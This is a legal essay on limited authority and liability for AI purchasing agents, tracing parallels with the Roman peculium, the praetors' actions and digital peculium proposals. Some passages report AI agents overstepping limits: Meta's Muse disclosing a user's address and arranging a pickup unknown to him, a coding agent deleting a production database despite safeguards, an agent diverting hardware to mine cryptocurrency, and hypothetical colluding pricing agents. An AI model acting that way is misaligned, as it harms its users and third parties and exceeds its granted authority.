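# Limited authority for AI agents and its historical models: the Roman peculium, ships sued in rem and limited partnerships

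## What it means to limit an AI agent's authority

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as ordering goods or making payments, without a person approving each step. People and firms now use agents to buy, sell and negotiate, so the law has to settle what an agent may do, how much its user can lose through it, and how its authority ends. Lawyers answered similar questions long ago for other intermediaries. A Roman master could let a slave trade with a fund, the peculium, and owed no more on the slave's contracts than the fund was worth. In maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship in its own name and collect from its value. In a limited partnership, a partner who stays out of management risks only the money he or she put in. Current proposals for AI agents resemble one of these arrangements, and some borrow from them deliberately.

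### Agents that buy and sell

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) calls language models "copilots", which produce content on request, and agents "autopilots", which plan and act. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could order groceries and book flights by clicking and typing in a web browser. By autumn 2026 such tools were mass-market products. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September, and OpenAI released a line of always-on assistants called dots. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts 2026) describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets such agents pay shops and settle parking tickets. In Mastercard's demonstration of a related tool, the maker of a granola bar gives her agent $400 for a social media campaign, and the agent spends it on images, music, a script and the advertising itself.

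Many payments by agents are far smaller and involve no shopper. A developer loads a digital wallet with stablecoins (tokens pegged to the dollar), and the agent uses them to buy data, computing power or the help of a stronger AI model. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports on x402, a protocol for automatic online payment. Agents and other users had made only about 1,500 x402 payments on the Base blockchain by the middle of 2025, but more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. A separate count, in EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026), puts the value of 136.7 million such payments at about $44 million, an average of some 32 cents. The researchers who made that count warn that the totals are weak evidence that anyone delivered a service. Some agents have much wider authority. Quinn (2026),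 in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market, an experimental shop in San Francisco where an agent named Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires the staff.

Legal trouble can start when it is unclear what an AI agent was authorized to do. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) recounts that Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew about none of this. While Meta was still investigating, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) said it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or had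 acted on authorization it already had.

### Principals, counterparties and authority

The principal is the person or firm for whom an agent acts, and the counterparty is whoever deals with the agent. "Principal" comes from the law of agency. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law that courts often follow, agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other consents. Both must be persons. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, concludes that a computer program cannot be an agent even when it serves as a go-between. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, starts from the similar premise that AI agents are not legal persons. Calling the shop or shopper a principal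 therefore implies nothing about the software's legal status. Lawyers disagree about how far courts should apply agency rules to software, but the concepts are the best available for working out what each party owes the others.

A mandate grants an agent authority and sets out what the agent may do, up to what amount and until when. Actual authority is what a reasonable agent would understand the mandate to allow, which is usually more than its literal wording covers. UNIDROIT's *Authority of Agents*, a chapter of model rules for international contracts, gives the example of a shipmaster who must deliver a cargo within ten days and whose ship breaks down on the way. The master may transfer the cargo to another ship without express permission, because the purpose of the job requires it.

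Kolt expects the same looseness with AI agents. A user might, for example, tell an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. This instruction sets a clear budget but leaves open the platform, the kinds of transaction and the means of finding customers, so the agent has to fill those gaps by interpretation.

UNIDROIT gives an example of an agent going beyond its mandate. A principal authorizes the agent to buy a fixed quantity of grain up to a fixed price, but the agent buys more grain at a higher price. The contract does not bind the principal, and the seller cannot enforce it.

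That rule alone would be harsh on sellers, who rarely see the private instructions, but the doctrine of apparent authority softens it. If the principal's own conduct leads the counterparty reasonably to believe that the agent has authority, the principal cannot later claim that the agent lacked it. A branch manager who hires a construction company to redecorate the branch binds the firm, even if head office had forbidden it, because branch managers can normally sign such contracts. The belief must rest on something the principal did, so the agent's own assurances are not enough. In Robb's sale, whatever he meant Muse to do, the buyer saw a listing that Robb had posted and messages from Robb's own account. If courts extend the doctrine to software, the buyer has a good argument that Muse had apparent authority.

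A principal can also accept an unauthorized deal after the fact, which is called ratification. DeMott's *Ratification* defines it as the principal's one-sided expression of assent to an earlier unauthorized act. A ratified deal binds the principal as if the agent had held actual authority from the start.

If the counterparty can show neither actual nor apparent authority, and the principal does not ratify, a human agent is personally liable. Under UNIDROIT's rules, the agent would have to put the counterparty in the position it would have been in under a valid contract, unless the counterparty knew or ought to have known that the agent lacked authority. For a cargo of oil, that means paying the difference between the contract price and the market price. The counterparty cannot recover this money from an AI agent, because the software owns nothing and no court can order it to pay. Unless the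 user or developer is liable on some other ground, the counterparty bears the loss, so the rules on authority matter more for AI agents than for human ones.

### Limits on acts, on money and on time

A mandate can restrict what an agent does, how much it spends and how long it may act. Commercial products now offer all three kinds of limit. In August 2026, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, launched wallets that let a business set a spending limit for each agent and restrict what it does through a list of approved merchants, according to *AI代理耗費五千萬美元加密貨幣 交易責任歸屬難題浮現* (葉, 2026). Amazon Web Services has added budget and time controls for payments that agents make through its platform, EconoTimes reports.

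These limits do not substitute for one another. A spending cap would not have helped Robb, whose agent spent no money. He needed a rule against giving out his address or closing a sale without asking him. A list of approved merchants does not stop an agent from buying a hundred times too much from one of them. An expiry date binds the agent, but others may not know about it. Under the Restatement, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts as long as the counterparty can reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority.

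The form of the limit also matters. An instruction works only if the agent follows it, while a control in the payment system blocks the transfer whatever the agent does. Neither is a rule about what the principal owes, but people who speak of "capping" an agent often confuse all three.

### Why a spending limit is not a liability cap

Suppose a shop gives its buying agent an account with $10,000 and tells it to spend no more than that. The agent orders $25,000 of goods from a supplier, which delivers them on credit. While collecting prices online, the agent also causes $40,000 of damage to the website of someone who has never dealt with the shop. The account still holds $10,000, and the shop has enough other assets to pay everyone.

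The spending limit has worked, and no more than $10,000 can leave the account. Yet the claims come to $65,000, because an agent can place an order on credit or damage a website without paying anything. A spending limit restricts what the agent can pay out. A liability cap is a legal rule that limits what claimants can recover from the principal to a set sum or fund. The shop gets a cap only if the law provides one or, for the supplier's claim, if the supplier agrees to one.

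Suppose that the shop is liable on both claims. With no cap, it pays $65,000. If the value of the account caps its liability and the two claimants share in proportion to their claims, the supplier receives about $3,850 and the stranger about $6,150, and they bear the remaining $55,000 themselves.

A spending limit can still have an indirect legal effect if the supplier knows about it. A supplier that knows about the $10,000 limit can hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent had authority to order $25,000 of goods, so the agent lacks apparent authority and the order does not bind the shop. But this rule only determines whether the shop owes anything on the contract. It does not reduce a $25,000 debt to $10,000, as a cap would.

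A limit on the agent's spending authority does not protect the shop against a stranger who made no contract and had no reason to ask what the agent was allowed to spend. The shop cannot solve that problem by agreement with its software provider or its bank because, as IMDA points out, a contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it.

Agents have already caused harm of this kind. IMDA cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards, and another agent that began diverting computing hardware to mine cryptocurrency. No limit on payments would have prevented either. Likewise, the average x402 payment of 32 cents is good evidence of what agents spend, but almost no evidence of how much harm they could cause.

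### Which assets, and which creditors

A legal cap works by dividing assets into pools and limiting which creditors can collect from each one. Lawyers call this asset partitioning.

Owner shielding is what most people mean by limited liability. It protects an owner's other assets from the creditors of a fund or company. If the shop had it, the supplier and the stranger could take the $10,000 but not the shop's premises, stock or main bank account.

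Entity shielding, conversely, protects the assets of the fund or company from the owner's personal creditors. If the shop also owes its landlord six months' rent, then without entity shielding the landlord can seize the $10,000 before the supplier does, leaving nothing for a supplier that relied on the account as security. With entity shielding, either the agent's own creditors are paid first or the landlord cannot reach the account at all.

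The two protections can exist separately. A regime might protect the shop but leave the account open to the landlord's claims, which would be bad for anyone who deals with the agent. An ordinary prepaid wallet provides neither protection, because the money in it is still the shop's.

The supplier and the stranger also differ in whether they chose to deal with the debtor, which affects how fair a cap looks. The supplier did choose, which makes it a voluntary creditor. It could have asked for payment in advance, demanded a guarantee from the shop, charged more for the risk or refused the order. The stranger is an involuntary creditor, like the victim of a road accident, and had none of these options. This difference still holds in practice, but it is less clear. A small supplier that sells through automated checkout to thousands of agents may never look at any of them, and IMDA's working group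 worried that parties with little bargaining power would end up accepting most of the risk.

### The present views

There are now four competing views. The first is to give the agent a digital peculium, a fund reserved for its obligations, without making the software a legal person. The second is to put the agent in charge of a separate company whose debts are paid from its own assets. Delaware has a draft bill for an Artificial Intelligence Company managed by an AI agent, but Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that the bill had not yet reached the state's legislature. The third is to reject any special cap on liability and hold users and developers liable in full. The fourth is that the most useful limits are technical ones, in payment and identity systems that stop an agent from transacting outside its mandate.

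Comparing these views with each other and with the older regimes requires asking the same four questions of each. The first is whether the regime caps the liability of the user, the developer or a passive investor. The second is whether the cap holds only against the supplier or also against strangers. The third is what the principal must do to keep the cap, such as putting in enough money, registering the arrangement or staying out of the agent's decisions. The fourth is how the arrangement ends, since counterparties may go on dealing with an agent after the principal has withdrawn its authority.

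## The Roman peculium and the master's limited debts

The early Roman rules favored masters. Whatever a slave acquired belonged to the master, who could also sue customers who owed the slave money. But the slave's own creditors could not sue anyone. A merchant who sold a slave wine on credit had no claim against the slave, who could not appear in court, or against the master, who had not made the contract. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, describe how this became a problem as Rome came to dominate the Mediterranean. Conquest brought in many more slaves, heads of households gave them businesses to run, and outsiders grew reluctant to deal with people whose promises no court would enforce.

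The praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, dealt with the problem piecemeal. From about the second century BC they created six actions through which a slave's creditor could sue the master, though historians still argue about the dates and the order. *Gai Institutiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, Gaius's textbook from the second century AD, sets out all six. The Digest, a collection of excerpts from the jurists that the emperor Justinian issued in the sixth century, preserves more detailed opinions. Scott translated it into English in *The Digest or Pandects* (1932). Sons and daughters in their father's power came under much the same rules as slaves.

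| Action | When a creditor could bring it | What the master owed |
|---|---|---|
| *Exercitoria* | The master had appointed the slave captain of a ship, and the contract concerned the ship | The whole debt |
| *Institoria* | The master had appointed the slave to manage a shop or other business, and the contract concerned that business | The whole debt |
| *Quod iussu* | The master had told the creditor to deal with the slave, or ratified the deal afterwards | The whole debt |
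| *De peculio* | The slave had made a contract without the master's authority | The debt, up to the value of the fund after the master's deductions |
| *De in rem verso* | The slave had used what he received for the master's benefit | The debt, up to the value of that benefit |
| *Tributoria* | The slave traded with the fund, and the master knew and did not object | A proportionate share of the trading stock, without the master's deductions |

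### Full liability for an appointment or an order

People who dealt with ships' captains needed the most protection. In Scott's translation, the jurist Ulpian explains that a customer can usually find out who a shop manager is before dealing with him, but a captain in a distant harbour may need supplies at once, leaving the supplier no time or opportunity to ask who he is. The ship's operator, meaning whoever took its earnings, therefore owed the captain's debts in full, whether the captain was free or a slave, and no matter whose slave he was.

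The terms of the captain's appointment limited the operator's liability. If the operator had appointed the captain only to collect freight charges, and the captain leased out the ship, the operator owed nothing on the lease. He was also not liable if he had appointed the captain to carry vegetables or hemp and the captain took on marble. But Ulpian held the operator liable for the contracts of a substitute appointed by the captain, even if the operator had expressly forbidden that appointment. The result resembles apparent authority, but Ulpian based it on the needs of people who use ships and did not ask whether the operator had misled anyone.

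Lenders had to take some care too. Africanus, another jurist in Scott's collection, considered a captain who borrowed money and said it was for repairs. The lender had to know that the ship needed repairs, but he did not have to prove that the captain had spent the money on the ship, since that would have required him to supervise the work himself. If he lent much more than the repairs required, he could not recover the whole loan from the operator. Africanus also raised the case of someone who lends money for a sail on an island where no one could buy one.

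The *actio institoria* applied the same approach on land. The manager might run a shop, lend money, farm an estate or carry clothes from door to door, and Gaius remarks in the Digest that many people put boys and girls in charge of their shops. The contract again had to fall within the manager's job. A master who had appointed a slave to buy goods was not bound by the slave's sales. But if the slave's job was to buy and sell oil, a person who lent him oil could recover from the master, as could a buyer who left a ring as a deposit on some oil and never got it back.

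To be liable under the *actio quod iussu*, the master had to authorize the creditor to deal with the slave. He could do so by letter, by messenger or in person, for a single contract or for all of them. Ulpian's example of a general authorization, in Scott's translation, is "Transact what business you desire with my slave Stichus, at my risk". A master who authorized a loan at six per cent interest owed what he had authorized, and a master who approved a contract afterwards was liable as if he had ordered it. Gaius justifies full liability in such cases on the ground that the creditor relied more on the master's credit than on the slave's.

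### Debts limited to the fund

Many slaves traded without an appointment or an order, using a peculium. Ulpian quotes an older jurist, Tubero, who defined the peculium as what a slave keeps, with the master's permission, separate from the master's accounts, less anything the slave owes the master. It could include land, goods, debts due from customers and other slaves, who might have funds of their own. The master had to hand the property over or treat it as handed over, since an entry in his books was not enough. He still legally owned all of it.

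Under the *actio de peculio*, the master owed the slave's contract debts up to the value of the peculium, even if he had not known about the contract. He could not escape this liability by forbidding people to deal with the slave, although a public notice did protect him from full liability as the employer of a manager. In the passages that Scott translates, the master was not liable at all if the slave guaranteed someone else's debt for reasons unconnected with the peculium.

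The judge set the cap by valuing the fund at the time of judgment, so a supplier who had given credit to a prosperous slave might find very little left when the case ended. A creditor could also sue over an empty fund and win if something had come into it before judgment. If he recovered only part of the debt and the fund later grew, he could sue again for the rest. To protect creditors, the judge added back whatever the master had removed in bad faith. Ulpian thought a master also acted in bad faith if he let the slave tangle up the fund's affairs to the creditors' disadvantage. Paying a genuine creditor was not bad faith, even if it left less for the others.

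A master who had benefited from the slave's contract could owe more than the fund was worth. In Gaius's example, a slave borrows 10,000 sesterces, pays 5,000 to one of his master's creditors and spends the rest on something else. The master owes the first 5,000 whatever the fund is worth, and the second 5,000 only as far as the fund covers it. A single lawsuit covered both claims, and the judge looked for a benefit to the master before he valued the fund.

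Jurists put much effort into defining what counted as a benefit. Grain for the household counted, even if it later burned in the master's granary. Decorative stucco on the master's house did not count unless he had agreed to it. If he had not, he still had to let the lender remove it if that would not damage the building. A loan also did not count if the slave told the lender that the money was for his master and then used it for something else. In Scott's translation, Ulpian says that the lender should have checked.

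A case in the Digest shows how little a supplier could recover even with two actions available. A landowner let a farm to his slave and gave him some oxen. They were unsuitable, so he told the slave to sell them and buy others with the money. The slave sold them but bought the new oxen on credit, then went bankrupt without paying. The seller sued the landowner, who still had the new oxen. Aubert (2009), in *Productive Investments in Agriculture*, explains the answer given by Servius, a jurist of the first century BC. The fund contained only what remained after deducting the slave's debts to his master. The landowner had benefited from the new oxen, but the proceeds of the old ones counted as payment for that benefit, so he owed only the difference in price. If the old oxen had sold for 800 and the new ones had cost 1,000, the seller would have recovered 200.

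In Aubert's view, the landowner was not fully liable either, because he had given his order to the slave and not to the seller, and a slave who rented a farm was not an appointed manager. The seller also found it very hard to prove his case. To show that the landowner had benefited, the seller had to know about the earlier sale and its price. To show that the fund was worth anything, he needed an independent audit of the master's and the slave's accounts and an inventory of the farm's equipment, which usually did not belong to the fund.

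### When the master was also a creditor

Most slaves who traded with a fund probably owed their masters something, and the *actio de peculio* and the *actio tributoria* treated those debts differently. Suppose a slave's fund holds 10,000 sesterces, all of it in the stock of one shop. The slave owes his master 2,000 and two suppliers 6,000 each. The master did not appoint the slave as manager, order any of the contracts or benefit from them.

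Under the *actio de peculio* the master deducts his 2,000 first, leaving 8,000. The supplier who gets judgment first takes 6,000 and the other takes the remaining 2,000. Priority depended on the date of judgment, so a supplier who sued earlier gained nothing if his rival's case finished sooner.

Ulpian defended the master's deduction with the fiction that the master, being closest to the slave, was presumed to have collected first. The argument is a little strained, because a slave could not owe anyone a debt under the civil law. Ulpian conceded elsewhere that when lawyers said a slave "owed" money, they were describing a fact, not a legal obligation. Still, the master could deduct a great deal, including, according to the texts in Scott, the slave's debts to other members of the household and losses from the slave's thefts. If a slave wounded himself, the master could deduct the cost of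 treatment but not the fall in the slave's value, since even slaves had a natural right to injure their own bodies.

The *actio tributoria* removed the master's deduction. It applied when a slave traded with goods from his fund and the master knew and did not object, whether or not he wanted the business to go on. The master then had to share the trading stock with the other creditors in proportion to what each was owed. In the example, claims total 14,000 and only 10,000 is available, so everyone receives five sevenths of what they are owed. The master gets about 1,429 and each supplier about 4,286. Compared with the *actio de peculio*, the slower supplier gains almost 2,300, mostly at the expense of the faster one.

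The jurist Julian used similar figures. In Scott's translation, a shop's stock is worth 30 gold coins, the master has lent the slave 15, and two other creditors have lent 30 between them. The master keeps 15 and gives the others the remaining 15. Julian says the master should have kept only 10 and given the others 10 each.

Because the master made the distribution himself, the creditors could sue him if he deliberately gave them too little, for example by paying himself first, selling the stock too cheaply or denying that he owed them anything. He was not liable for an honest mistake. He could also avoid making the distribution by handing over the goods for an arbiter to divide. A creditor who came forward early had to promise, with security, to return part of his share if others turned up later.

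Equal treatment could leave a creditor worse off, because the sharing rule covered only the business's stock, sale proceeds, tools and any slaves bought with the profits, not the rest of the fund. Gaius points out that a slave might trade with a quarter or a third of his fund and keep the rest elsewhere. If only 4,000 of the 10,000 in the example were trading stock, each supplier would get about 1,714 by sharing. Even the slower supplier would then do better under the *actio de peculio*, which would still give him 2,000. A creditor had to choose between the two actions for each claim, so he needed a fairly good idea of how the slave had invested the fund.

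Ulpian also treated each of a slave's businesses separately. If a slave had one shop in Rome and another across the Tiber, the suppliers of each shop shared only in that shop's stock. The same applied if he made cloaks and also wove linen. Ulpian reasoned that the suppliers had given credit to the business more than to the slave. Otherwise, one set of creditors might collect from goods that another had supplied.

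Together, the six actions made a master owe more as he became more involved. Ulpian and Paul, another jurist in Scott's translation, applied this to a slave who operated a ship. A master who consented owed all the debts, one who merely knew had to share the trading assets, and one who knew nothing owed no more than the peculium held after his deductions. Heine and Quintavalla think the actions gave masters a reason to supervise their slaves, and the threat of full liability for a badly chosen manager probably did. But a master whose slave traded with a peculium also had a reason not to look too closely, since he lost his deduction if he knew about the trade.

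### Surrendering the wrongdoer

These rules did not apply to a stranger whom the slave had robbed or injured. The victim instead brought a noxal action, and the master could either pay the damages or surrender the slave. Gaius thought it unjust for a master to lose more than the slave himself because of the slave's misdeed. For theft, at least, the rule went back to the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest code, and was older than the praetors' six actions.

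The slave's value therefore in effect capped the master's liability. If a slave worth 5,000 did 3,000 of damage, a master who cared only about money would pay. If the damage was 40,000, he would hand over the slave, and the victim would lose 35,000. The size of the peculium made no difference to this choice. A victim might get even less if the slave died a natural death, because the master could then satisfy the judgment by handing over the body.

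Noxal liability followed the wrongdoer. If the master sold the slave, the victim sued the buyer. If the master freed him, the victim sued the former slave, and the master was no longer liable. A master wronged by his own slave had no action, because the law recognized no obligation between them.

The rules for wrongs could still reduce what the slave's suppliers collected. A master who paid damages could deduct the payment from the fund, according to the texts in Scott, while a master who surrendered the slave deducted nothing. In the earlier example, if the master paid a victim 3,000, the two suppliers would have 5,000 to collect under the *actio de peculio* instead of 8,000. They would in effect pay most or all of the victim's compensation.

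In some cases a master or employer could not rely on surrender. A ship's operator was liable for wrongs committed by the crew, though not for contracts made by ordinary sailors. Ulpian reasoned that an operator who hires sailors does not invite anyone to make contracts with them, but should make sure that they are neither careless nor dishonest. A master who had profited from a slave's theft also had to give up the profit.

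### What the slave stood to gain

The hope of freedom gave a slave a reason to increase the peculium, even though it belonged to his master, who could take it away at any time. Masters often let slaves save in the fund and buy their freedom with it, so each profitable sale could bring a slave closer to being freed. The master collected the price and could put it towards a replacement. The Digest includes in the fund what a slave saved through his own thrift and gifts he earned by some service. If a master, while still alive, freed a slave and did not take the fund back, jurists presumed that he had given it to the slave, who then began his free life with some capital.

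A slave could not enforce this expectation if his master changed his mind, and manumission, the formal grant of freedom, was probably less common than people often assume. But the arrangement gave the slave something to lose if he wasted the fund when his master could not watch every transaction.

Lending to a slave who wanted to buy his freedom was risky. Suppose a slave worth 5,000 borrowed 7,000, paid it to his master and became free. According to the jurist Javolenus, in Scott's translation, the lender could not claim that the money had benefited the master, because the master had given up a slave in return. Ulpian allowed the claim only for the amount above the slave's value, here 2,000. The lender risked losing the other 5,000 unless the peculium held enough to cover it.

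The incentive depended on the slave being a person who wanted to be free. Heine and Quintavalla accept that this may affect how the incentives worked, but think it matters less to the basic problem that a master cannot predict or control everything an intermediary does. Their view seems right for the rules about creditors, but it explains less convincingly why slaves managed their funds well, since the master relied on the slave's hope of freedom as well as on the limit to his own losses.

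### An early company, or something less

Historians disagree about how far this amounted to a business organization. Abatino, Dari-Mattiacci and Perotti (2011), in *Depersonalization of business in ancient Rome*, regard the slave-run business as the functional equivalent of a modern corporation. Roman partners were personally liable and Roman law restricted agency, but a master could avoid both problems by having a slave run the business. Because the slave was not a legal person, he could neither own the business nor be sued by its creditors. On this view, the end of slavery and the fall of the Empire stopped a development that might otherwise have continued.

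*Incomplete Organizations* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire 2014) applies a stricter test. It requires entity shielding, which protects a business's assets from its owner's personal creditors. The slave-run business fails this test. If the master in the example had also borrowed 50,000 to build a villa and could not repay it, the villa's lender could compete with the two suppliers for the shop's stock. A careful supplier therefore had to investigate the master's finances as well as the shop's. The main advantage of a separate business entity is that it spares creditors this work.

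The rules in the Digest mostly support Hansmann and colleagues on this point. In a modern company, the owners are paid after all the creditors. Under the *actio de peculio*, the master came first, at least for what the slave owed him, and the *actio tributoria* only ranked him equally with the suppliers. Ulpian's separation of the two shops is the closest thing to entity shielding in these texts, but it protected each shop's suppliers only from the other's, not from the master's personal lenders. The master did have a good deal of owner shielding if he had not appointed the slave, ordered the contract or benefited from it.

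The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In a later chapter, *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses*, Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci (2020) claim only "a small measure of entity shielding" for these businesses. Hansmann and colleagues accept that the Romans could invent a proper entity, and they identify one, the *societas publicanorum*, which resembled a limited partnership but was mostly confined to firms with state contracts. They suggest that in ordinary trade the extended Roman family did much of what such an entity would do, since it was itself a lasting legal unit and a single prosperous family could usually finance a typical business.

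Other historians doubt that slave-run businesses were common or well organized. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci collect their objections. Mayer-Maly thought it hard to tell how widespread such businesses were. Montanari thought they were not widespread, and added that masters did not really have limited liability if creditors could sue them for benefits received. Bürge argued that jointly owned slaves were often workers rather than managers, and that the business was fragile because any co-owner could demand a division of the common property. These objections mostly concern slaves owned by several investors together, the arrangement most like a company. They weaken the simpler picture of one master whose slave ran a shop or a farm much less.

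In the abstract reproduced in Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on Roman Business Associations* (2014), Fleckner treats the jointly owned slave's peculium as one of three forms that Romans could use for joint ventures. None produced large firms with publicly traded shares, and he thinks this was largely because investors could not easily commit capital for long.

Aubert thinks the sums involved were larger. He argues that by the beginning of the Empire, and possibly much earlier, Italian landowners were investing significant amounts in farming, partly by giving funds to slaves who managed or rented their land. His evidence comes largely from legal disputes such as the one about the oxen, which make it likely that slaves bought and sold valuable property on credit. We cannot tell from these disputes how many slaves did so, because the jurists selected cases for their legal interest.

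Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci accept that most of the businesses were small or medium-sized but do not think this made the form unimportant. They attribute the size to the difficulty of running anything larger. Owners had to monitor the slave manager and each other, and the manager had to monitor any slaves under him. Creditors knew less than the master about the state of the fund and had to compete with one another for its assets. The praetors' actions eased these problems enough for small businesses to get credit, but not enough for them to raise much capital.

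## The case for giving an AI agent a fund without legal personality

Several lawyers have proposed a digital version of the peculium for AI agents. An agent's owner would set aside a sum, and people who dealt with the agent could collect up to that sum from the owner. In the clearest versions, the owner keeps title to the money, and creditors sue the owner.

### What the fund is for

The obvious alternative to a fund is to make the owner pay for whatever the agent does. Andrew Katz, a technology lawyer, accepts in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (Society for Computers and Law, 2008) that this works well for an agent with one job and tight constraints, but he is less satisfied with it when agents choose their own counterparties and negotiate terms. If a programming error makes an agent agree to wildly inflated prices, either the owner has to pay them or the owner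 can disown the deals, to the sellers' detriment. Neither side can easily measure that risk in advance.

Members of an exchange can avoid the problem by signing a framework agreement that settles who owes what. Katz calls this a "walled garden" and objects that it keeps out nonmembers. Ten traders can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so a small club gives up most of the possible deals. If each agent had a fund behind it, strangers could trade without joining an exchange.

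In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), Pagallo worries more about the owner. He thinks strict liability will make people hesitate to use machines that would benefit them, and he wants to protect owners from ruin while still giving counterparties something to collect from.

A fund also avoids the argument over whether software should be a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Experts objected strongly, and the Commission left the idea out of its plans the following year. Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, points out that the European Union itself existed for almost two decades without legal personality, and that robots would not need it for registries, insurance or a modern peculium either. His book was less clear, suggesting that robots might be "personally"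 accountable, so that sometimes only the robot would pay. If that means suing the robot, the law would again have to address whether the robot is a person.

### A register, a notice and a phone app

Katz would let owners cap their liability for an agent by registering it and providing a ring-fenced fund backed by an insurer or another financial institution. Owners who did not register would face the ordinary rules, which probably means full liability. The institution would presumably want a deposit of the full amount at first, but could accept a smaller deposit and an annual fee once it knew the agent's record. The cap would not apply to fraud, or to dangerous goods that killed or injured someone.

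Counterparties could look up the owner, the institution, the size of the fund and the claims that might still arise from earlier deals. If the fund is $10,000 and the agent has two open deals with agreed maximum exposures of $4,000 and $3,000, the next counterparty would see that only $3,000 is free. An entry would disappear when the time for claims ran out or when both sides said they were satisfied. Roman suppliers had no such list. Katz admits that keeping it up to date is the hardest part. For payments of a few cents, negotiating and recording an exposure could easily cost more than the deal is worth.

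Pagallo's proposal is less specific. His example is i-Jeeves, a robotic assistant that plans a professor's lectures in Oxford, Barcelona, Heidelberg, Athens and Paris and books the flights and hotels. The professor would owe no more than the value of the robot's "portfolio", plus any compulsory insurance. As a model for public notice, Pagallo cites the Digest, which required a master's notice to stand in front of the shop, in letters readable from the ground, and in Greek or Latin depending on the place. But that rule concerned appointed shop managers. It let a master warn customers not to deal with the manager, or to deal only on certain conditions, but it did not tell them what a peculium was worth, as a modern notice would have to.

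Takashi Izumo, a Japanese legal scholar, calls the fund a "chrysalis" institution in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, suited to robots that are not yet fully autonomous. *A Study on Digital Specific Property (Digital Peculium)* (Izumo 2019) gives the rules in more detail, using the example of a driverless taxi owned by James. The taxi drives itself to Emily's garage with a dented bumper, and the repair would cost $1,000. If the taxi's fund is $500, Emily has to ask James first, because she cannot charge him for the excess if she knew, or could have known, that the fund was too small. If the fund is $10,000, James has to pay even if he did not want the repair. An owner who plans to scrap the taxi at its next breakdown can lower the fund so that the garage has to ask before repairing it.

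The money would sit in a dedicated account that James still owns. Emily would check the balance with a phone app or a code on the taxi. A Roman judge valued the fund at judgment, but Izumo would fix the value when the payment is ready to go through, because automated trade cannot wait for a lawsuit. He excludes investment and pure software. The fund must be attached to a clearly bounded machine, such as a taxi, a refrigerator or an automated warehouse. This requirement rules out most of today's shopping agents, although a register like Katz's might identify a software agent well enough.

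A cap matters more when a loss exceeds the price than it does in the bumper example, where a garage that can see a $500 limit could hardly rely on apparent authority for a $1,000 repair anyway. Suppose an agent with a $10,000 fund sells a machine part for $2,000, which is within its authority, and a defect in the part costs the buyer's factory $30,000. If the seller is liable for that loss, no rule about authority will reduce it. A digital peculium would limit the seller's liability to the $10,000 in the fund, and the buyer would bear the remaining $20,000.

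### One remedy among six

Heine and Quintavalla think that advocates of the peculium have focused on one Roman remedy and neglected the other five. They divide the problems of AI into three kinds. Autonomy risk arises when an AI makes its own decisions. Association risk arises when an AI works so closely with a person that nobody can tell whose decision caused the harm. Network risk arises when several AIs together produce a result that no person chose.

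For autonomous decisions they suggest two rules. An owner who gives an AI a job would be fully liable for tasks within that job, like a master who appointed a shop manager, while liability for anything else might shift to the producer or programmer. An AI that finds its own opportunities and makes contracts its owner did not foresee could have a capped fund, perhaps with insurance for harm outside contracts. This division makes sense, but the cap would cover rather few agents, because most agents that buy and sell have a job. A shop that sets up an agent to order stock, for example, looks much more like the master who appointed a manager than the one who let a slave trade on his own.

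Heine and Quintavalla's example of association risk is a surgeon working with a surgical robot. If nobody can tell whether the surgeon or the robot made the mistake, they would make the robot's owner compensate the patient because the owner benefited from the collaboration. They take this from the *actio de in rem verso*, but that action covered contracts and limited liability to the benefit received. If a hospital owns the robot and earns $20,000 from an operation that does $500,000 of harm, the patient would get at most $20,000 under the Roman rule. Heine and Quintavalla evidently want the patient to recover in full, so they use the benefit to justify liability but not to limit it. That may well be a good rule, but it is closer to an employer's responsibility for its staff than to any remedy the praetors created.

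The Roman rule fits Izumo's taxi example much better. If Emily's repair of the taxi's engine costs more than the fund holds, and James puts the taxi back into service, Izumo would let her recover the excess from James because he has gained from the repair.

As an example of network risk, Heine and Quintavalla imagine flight-booking systems that learn to keep prices high together. A court would identify the owners by their gains, create a pool and divide it proportionally among the victims, as under the *actio tributoria*. But the Roman action divided an existing trading stock. Colluding airlines have no shared fund, so the court must first decide how much each should contribute, which the Roman rule doesn't address. Suppose three airlines gain $6 million, $3 million and $1 million, while travelers lose $12 million, including the value of trips they gave up. If each airline contributes only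 its gains, the victims recover five sixths of their losses. An airline that thought it would be caught only half the time could still expect to profit.

Their stronger example is an owner who lets an AI make too many risky trades and secures her own gains while other people's claims go unpaid. The *actio tributoria* dealt with much the same problem, a master who knew about the slave's trade and wanted to be paid first. Izumo would bar owners from lending money to their robots, so the owners would have no debt to deduct.

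More broadly, Heine and Quintavalla recommend offering several remedies and letting the people concerned choose the one that suits them. Much depends on who chooses. A Roman creditor often chose which action to bring after the deal had gone wrong, but if owners choose before the deal, most will presumably take the cap on liability. Heine and Quintavalla acknowledge that setting the starting point means deciding whom to favor. Starting with limited liability lets owners experiment without fear of bankruptcy, while starting with full liability puts third parties first.

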